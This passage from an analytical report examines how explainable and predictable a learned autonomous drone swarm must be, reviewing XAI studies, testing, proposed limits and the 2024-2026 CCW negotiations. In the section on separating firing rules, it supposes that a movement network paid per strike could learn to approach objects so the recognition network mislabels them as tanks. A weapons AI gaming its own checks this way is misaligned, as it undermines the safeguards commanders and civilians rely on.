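However, this evidence is about ordinary behaviour. An officer who knows that the drones usually search the ridge first can plan around that, but may be no better at predicting the one mission in 100 in which a drone hits a bus. The studies didn't test whether people could predict rare and harmful mistakes, which is what a weapons reviewer most wants to know.

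Results from simpler settings are mixed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood a single agent playing a strategy game. Participants saw either which parts of the screen most affected the agent's choice, which kinds of reward it expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

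Explanations can even do harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate the prices of New York flats. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. An officer looking at a screen full of reasons could have the same trouble, although pricing flats is very different from overseeing drones.

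Researchers are still working out what needs to be explained about swarms in particular. In a 2023 study, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn surveyed 26 swarm experts, partly to find out what questions explanations of a swarm should answer.

Nathan Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) makes the most direct case against treating explainability as essential. Wood argues that many autonomous military systems contain no AI, so the issue doesn't arise, and that most of the others use AI simple enough to explain. For the few that are opaque, he thinks explanations mainly help the designers and the people who fix faults, while users need to know how the system behaves and how to work with it. He also worries that calling a system explainable could make users trust it too much, which fits the experiments on flat prices.

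Wood is probably right about the commander, who launches the example swarm based on a forecast and has no time to study reasons. His preferred alternative, better teamwork between people and machines, suits this weapon less well because teamwork needs repeated contact. The commander makes one decision, at launch, and afterward an operator can do little except recall the drones.

His point about designers also matters here. A commander may not need an explanation of the network's behaviour, but commanders and lawyers depend on the developers' forecast, which an explanation can improve. Suppose testers find that the network misclassifies some tractors as tanks at dusk. If engineers discover that it is reacting to any long, thin shape on top of a vehicle, they can predict that a lorry carrying pipes could also be mistaken for a tank, although no test included one. If they can't find the cause,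 they know only about the tractors.

### Tests in place of explanations

The second premise allows a long enough test record to substitute for understanding, as with aspirin, and the argument would be much weaker if it didn't. After 299 clean and representative missions over open desert, a commander could rely on the example swarm there even if no one understood how its network worked.

Simulated missions alone would be much weaker evidence. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, concludes from the record of self-driving cars that developers need real-world testing to uncover hidden failures. She warns that testing weapons AI only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights, and urges governments to invest in physical test ranges.

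A humanitarian argument also supports relying on tests. Suppose piloted drones hit the wrong object in one out of 100 attacks over open country, and the example swarm does so in one out of 200. Over 600 attacks, the piloted drones would make six mistakes and the swarm three. Anyone who banned the swarm because it is opaque would have to justify the three extra mistakes to the people harmed by them.

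This seems a strong argument against a total ban, but it depends on measuring both weapons under the same conditions. Near farms, where the swarm gets one attack in ten wrong, the same 600 attacks would include 60 mistakes. An enemy who found a weakness shared by all twenty drones could also raise the error rate suddenly, whereas different pilots are less likely to be fooled the same way at once.

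Premise 3 is therefore false where the tests are good and the conditions stable, and true in many other cases. Opacity matters because it limits how far anyone can extrapolate from the tests. Engineers can often use a readable rule to work out what will happen in a situation they never tried, but they mostly can't do this with an unexplained network. The case for keeping a swarm close to its tested conditions is therefore stronger for an opaque swarm than for a readable one with the same test score.

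### Banning unpredictable weapons

Since 2021, the ICRC has called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain (ICRC, 2022).

Whether the ban would cover the example swarm depends on what "explain" means. On a strict reading it would, even in an empty desert, because nobody can explain the swarm's individual choices. But the wording refers to explaining the weapon's effects. An investigator might do that by showing that a drone hit a bus because the network had labelled it a tank, even if the investigator couldn't show why the network labelled it that way.

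A ban tied to the circumstances of use, like the one in the December 2025 draft, avoids much of this difficulty. It would allow the swarm over well-tested desert and prohibit it in a town where nobody could forecast its effects. It would also leave each state to decide when a forecast is good enough, which is a serious weakness if the state urgently wants to use the weapon.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further rules that don't depend on whether a network is predictable. One would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The example swarm's target description would have to change from "armoured vehicles" to something like "tanks", which would also help protect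 armoured ambulances.

The other rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present, or whose target profile represents people. The example swarm appears to comply because its written target profile covers only vehicles, but a network can learn a different profile in training. If vehicles were easy to hit in training while their crews were climbing out, the network might have learned to treat people beside a vehicle as a sign of a good target. Testers could look for this by simulating identical vehicles with and without people beside them, and checking whether the people make an attack more likely.

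### Setting a maximum failure rate

A state could instead set a limit on unintended engagements, such as no more than one mission in 100, regardless of why the network acts as it does. The same limit would apply to opaque and readable weapons, and developers would know in advance what they had to prove.

Whether a swarm meets a limit on mistaken attacks can depend on whether the limit is set per attack or per mission. If one attack in 200 is mistaken and the swarm makes six attacks per mission, about 3 per cent of missions over open country include a mistake. The swarm would meet a limit of one mistaken attack in 100 but exceed a limit of one mission in 100 with a mistaken attack. A developer who helped write the rule would presumably prefer to count attacks.

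A single failure rate also doesn't reflect differences in harm, since hitting an empty tractor and hitting a full bus each count as one failure. A threshold, like any test result, means little unless the approval also specifies the conditions. Even then, a swarm that exactly met a limit of one unintended engagement per 100 missions would be expected to cause ten in 1,000 missions. A threshold is useful as a minimum requirement, but it isn't enough to establish whether a particular attack is lawful.

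### Keeping the decision to fire out of the network

A third option is to let the network control only movement and to write the rules for attacking by hand. The drones would still learn how to search, keep their distance and avoid obstacles. A separate program would release a weapon only if, for example:

- two drones on clearly different sides of an object have both labelled it a tank
- neither has detected a person within 50 metres of it
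- the object is not already burning
- the attacking drone holds the permit for that square of the box.

Lawyers could read this program, and engineers could replay it after every attack. If a drone hit a tank beside a house, they could find which condition should have stopped the attack. A later change to the movement network wouldn't alter the written rules.

The labels would still come from a recognition network. Suppose two drones each mistake a certain tractor for a tank once in 100 sightings. If their errors were independent, both would make the mistake once in 10,000 sightings. But if the second drone repeats the first one's mistake half the time because both run the same network, both will make it once in 200. A second drone with a different type of sensor would probably be a better check than one with the same camera.

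Training could also undermine the separation. If the movement network still earns 100 points for each strike, it may learn to approach objects from whichever angles lead the recognition network to classify them as tanks. The written rules would be unchanged, but their inputs would be less reliable. Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding the movement network for getting clear views of an object, whatever the object turns out to be.

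For the example swarm, this remedy deals most directly with opacity because it makes every attack subject to a written rule. It reduces performance somewhat, since the drones will sometimes miss the chance to attack a lawful target while waiting for a second view. That reduction seems acceptable near farms but perhaps unnecessary over an empty desert.

### Capping size, area and time

Many people who accept that learned swarms are opaque think it is enough to limit their use. Under the rolling text, for example, states should ensure that the weapon's effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled" by the people responsible, including by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

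A strict version for the example swarm might allow five drones in a 1 km by 1 km box for five minutes. At most five attacks could then occur, and the drones would form ten pairs instead of 190.

A smaller box and a shorter mission reduce the chance that a civilian vehicle enters the box during the mission. Suppose one enters the original box every ten minutes on average. If arrivals are independent, the chance of at least one during a thirty-minute mission is 95 per cent. The smaller box has a quarter of the perimeter, so if arrivals are proportional to perimeter, one vehicle enters every forty minutes on average. The chance of at least one during a five-minute mission is then about 12 per cent.

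The smaller mission also searches a sixteenth of the area, so the commander would have to fly sixteen of them to cover the original box. Across all sixteen, an average of two civilian vehicles would enter the boxes in use, compared with three in the original mission. The larger benefit is that the commander makes sixteen decisions instead of one, and can look at fresh surveillance before each.

Caps are therefore useful even to people who don't understand the network. But like the enforced limits described earlier, they don't improve the drones' choices, so near civilians they work best when combined with hand-written rules for firing.

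### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new restrictions argue that the law of war already provides a framework for autonomous weapons. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States takes this view and prefers something like guidelines to a binding treaty. Russia, India and Turkey support that position.

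At a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions. He added that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

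These points are reasonable, though limited. A swarm that can't be directed at a military objective is already unlawful without a new treaty. The ICRC itself describes the draft rules on predictability as putting into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The United States also requires rigorous testing under its own directive, so its opposition to a treaty doesn't show that it wants untested swarms.

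Existing law is much less clear about how well a state must be able to predict a weapon's behavior, or what evidence it needs. Two states could secretly reach opposite conclusions from the same trial results. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches could undermine the law. Common rules on testing and limits would reduce that risk if they were specific. If a treaty only required weapons to be "explainable", states would disagree about what that word means.

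### How the predictability rules disappeared

Negotiators have put explicit requirements for predictability into the CCW text and taken them out again more than once:

| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| November 2024 draft | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| December 2025 draft | Effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control |
| July 2026 draft | All four earlier qualities, plus a ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited |
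| September 2026 report | None of the four qualities, but the weapon's use and anticipated effects must be understandable |

Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* welcomed the four qualities but said the draft still lacked a clear duty on users to understand the system and its potential effects in context. When the December 2025 version dropped the four words, Human Rights Watch asked for them to be restored, arguing that human control isn't meaningful without them. One advantage of the change is that "anticipated and controlled" describes what people must be able to do, so the example swarm could meet that requirement through good tests and tight limits without anyone explaining the network.

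The July 2026 draft restored the words. At the start of the September session, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep them, as well as the limits on scale, time and area and the rule that only a human may change the mission's parameters. The example swarm's frozen weights would make that rule easier to meet.

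The words were cut before the week ended. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed the requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, along with a provision requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Read literally, that provision would have ruled out the example swarm as designed, since nobody reviews its targets after launch. Its removal probably matters more for this weapon than the loss of "explainable".

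According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final report still describes which weapons it covers, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told a later meeting that the report also rests on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. He didn't say which people, so a state could argue that its engineers' understanding is enough, while Article 36 would want the commander to understand as well.

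Paragraph 32 of the July draft contained the rule against effects that can't be anticipated and limited. Some version of the rule probably survived, because in a statement on the last day, recorded by the United Nations, Turkey still counted paragraph 32 among the passages worded as "must". Turkey added that those passages only reflect existing obligations, and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. A country buying a foreign swarm therefore couldn't rely on the report to get the seller's training records.

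In the same record, the chair explained that the report covers weapons based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that people have selected and a general class of targets, as the Pentagon's directive does. The single-column version of the example swarm might therefore avoid senior review in Washington, where the developer's intention matters, but still fall within the CCW's description if its software could also hunt for any tank.

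### The decision in November

Supporters of a treaty had a majority going into the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own, higher tally in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

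Most of these supporters were not asking for a ban on every autonomous weapon. Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reports that the joint appeal issued by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC in August called for prohibitions and restrictions, but not a blanket ban. A treaty on those lines could have allowed the example swarm under strict conditions.

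The CCW decides by consensus, however, so one state can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's plan for a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened during the week. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, states had settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

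Løvold favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure. The conference president, Julien Thoni, was more hopeful. He told AFP that the work would take place over the next two years and should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Both descriptions can be true, because the mandate permits a binding protocol but doesn't guarantee one, and either the United States or Russia can prevent it.

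Outside this forum, the United States has also opposed a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it voted against the resolution in 2025, after supporting a similar one the year before, and said the new one risked leading to global governance of the technology.

Treaty supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could write stricter rules on testing and limits without needing consent from Russia or the United States. But neither country joined the cluster munitions ban, and a swarm treaty without them would not bind two of the countries most likely to field such weapons. A consensus text could bind them if they joined it, though its rules would probably be weaker. In the meantime, the November decision gives a state reviewing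 the example swarm no new test to apply.
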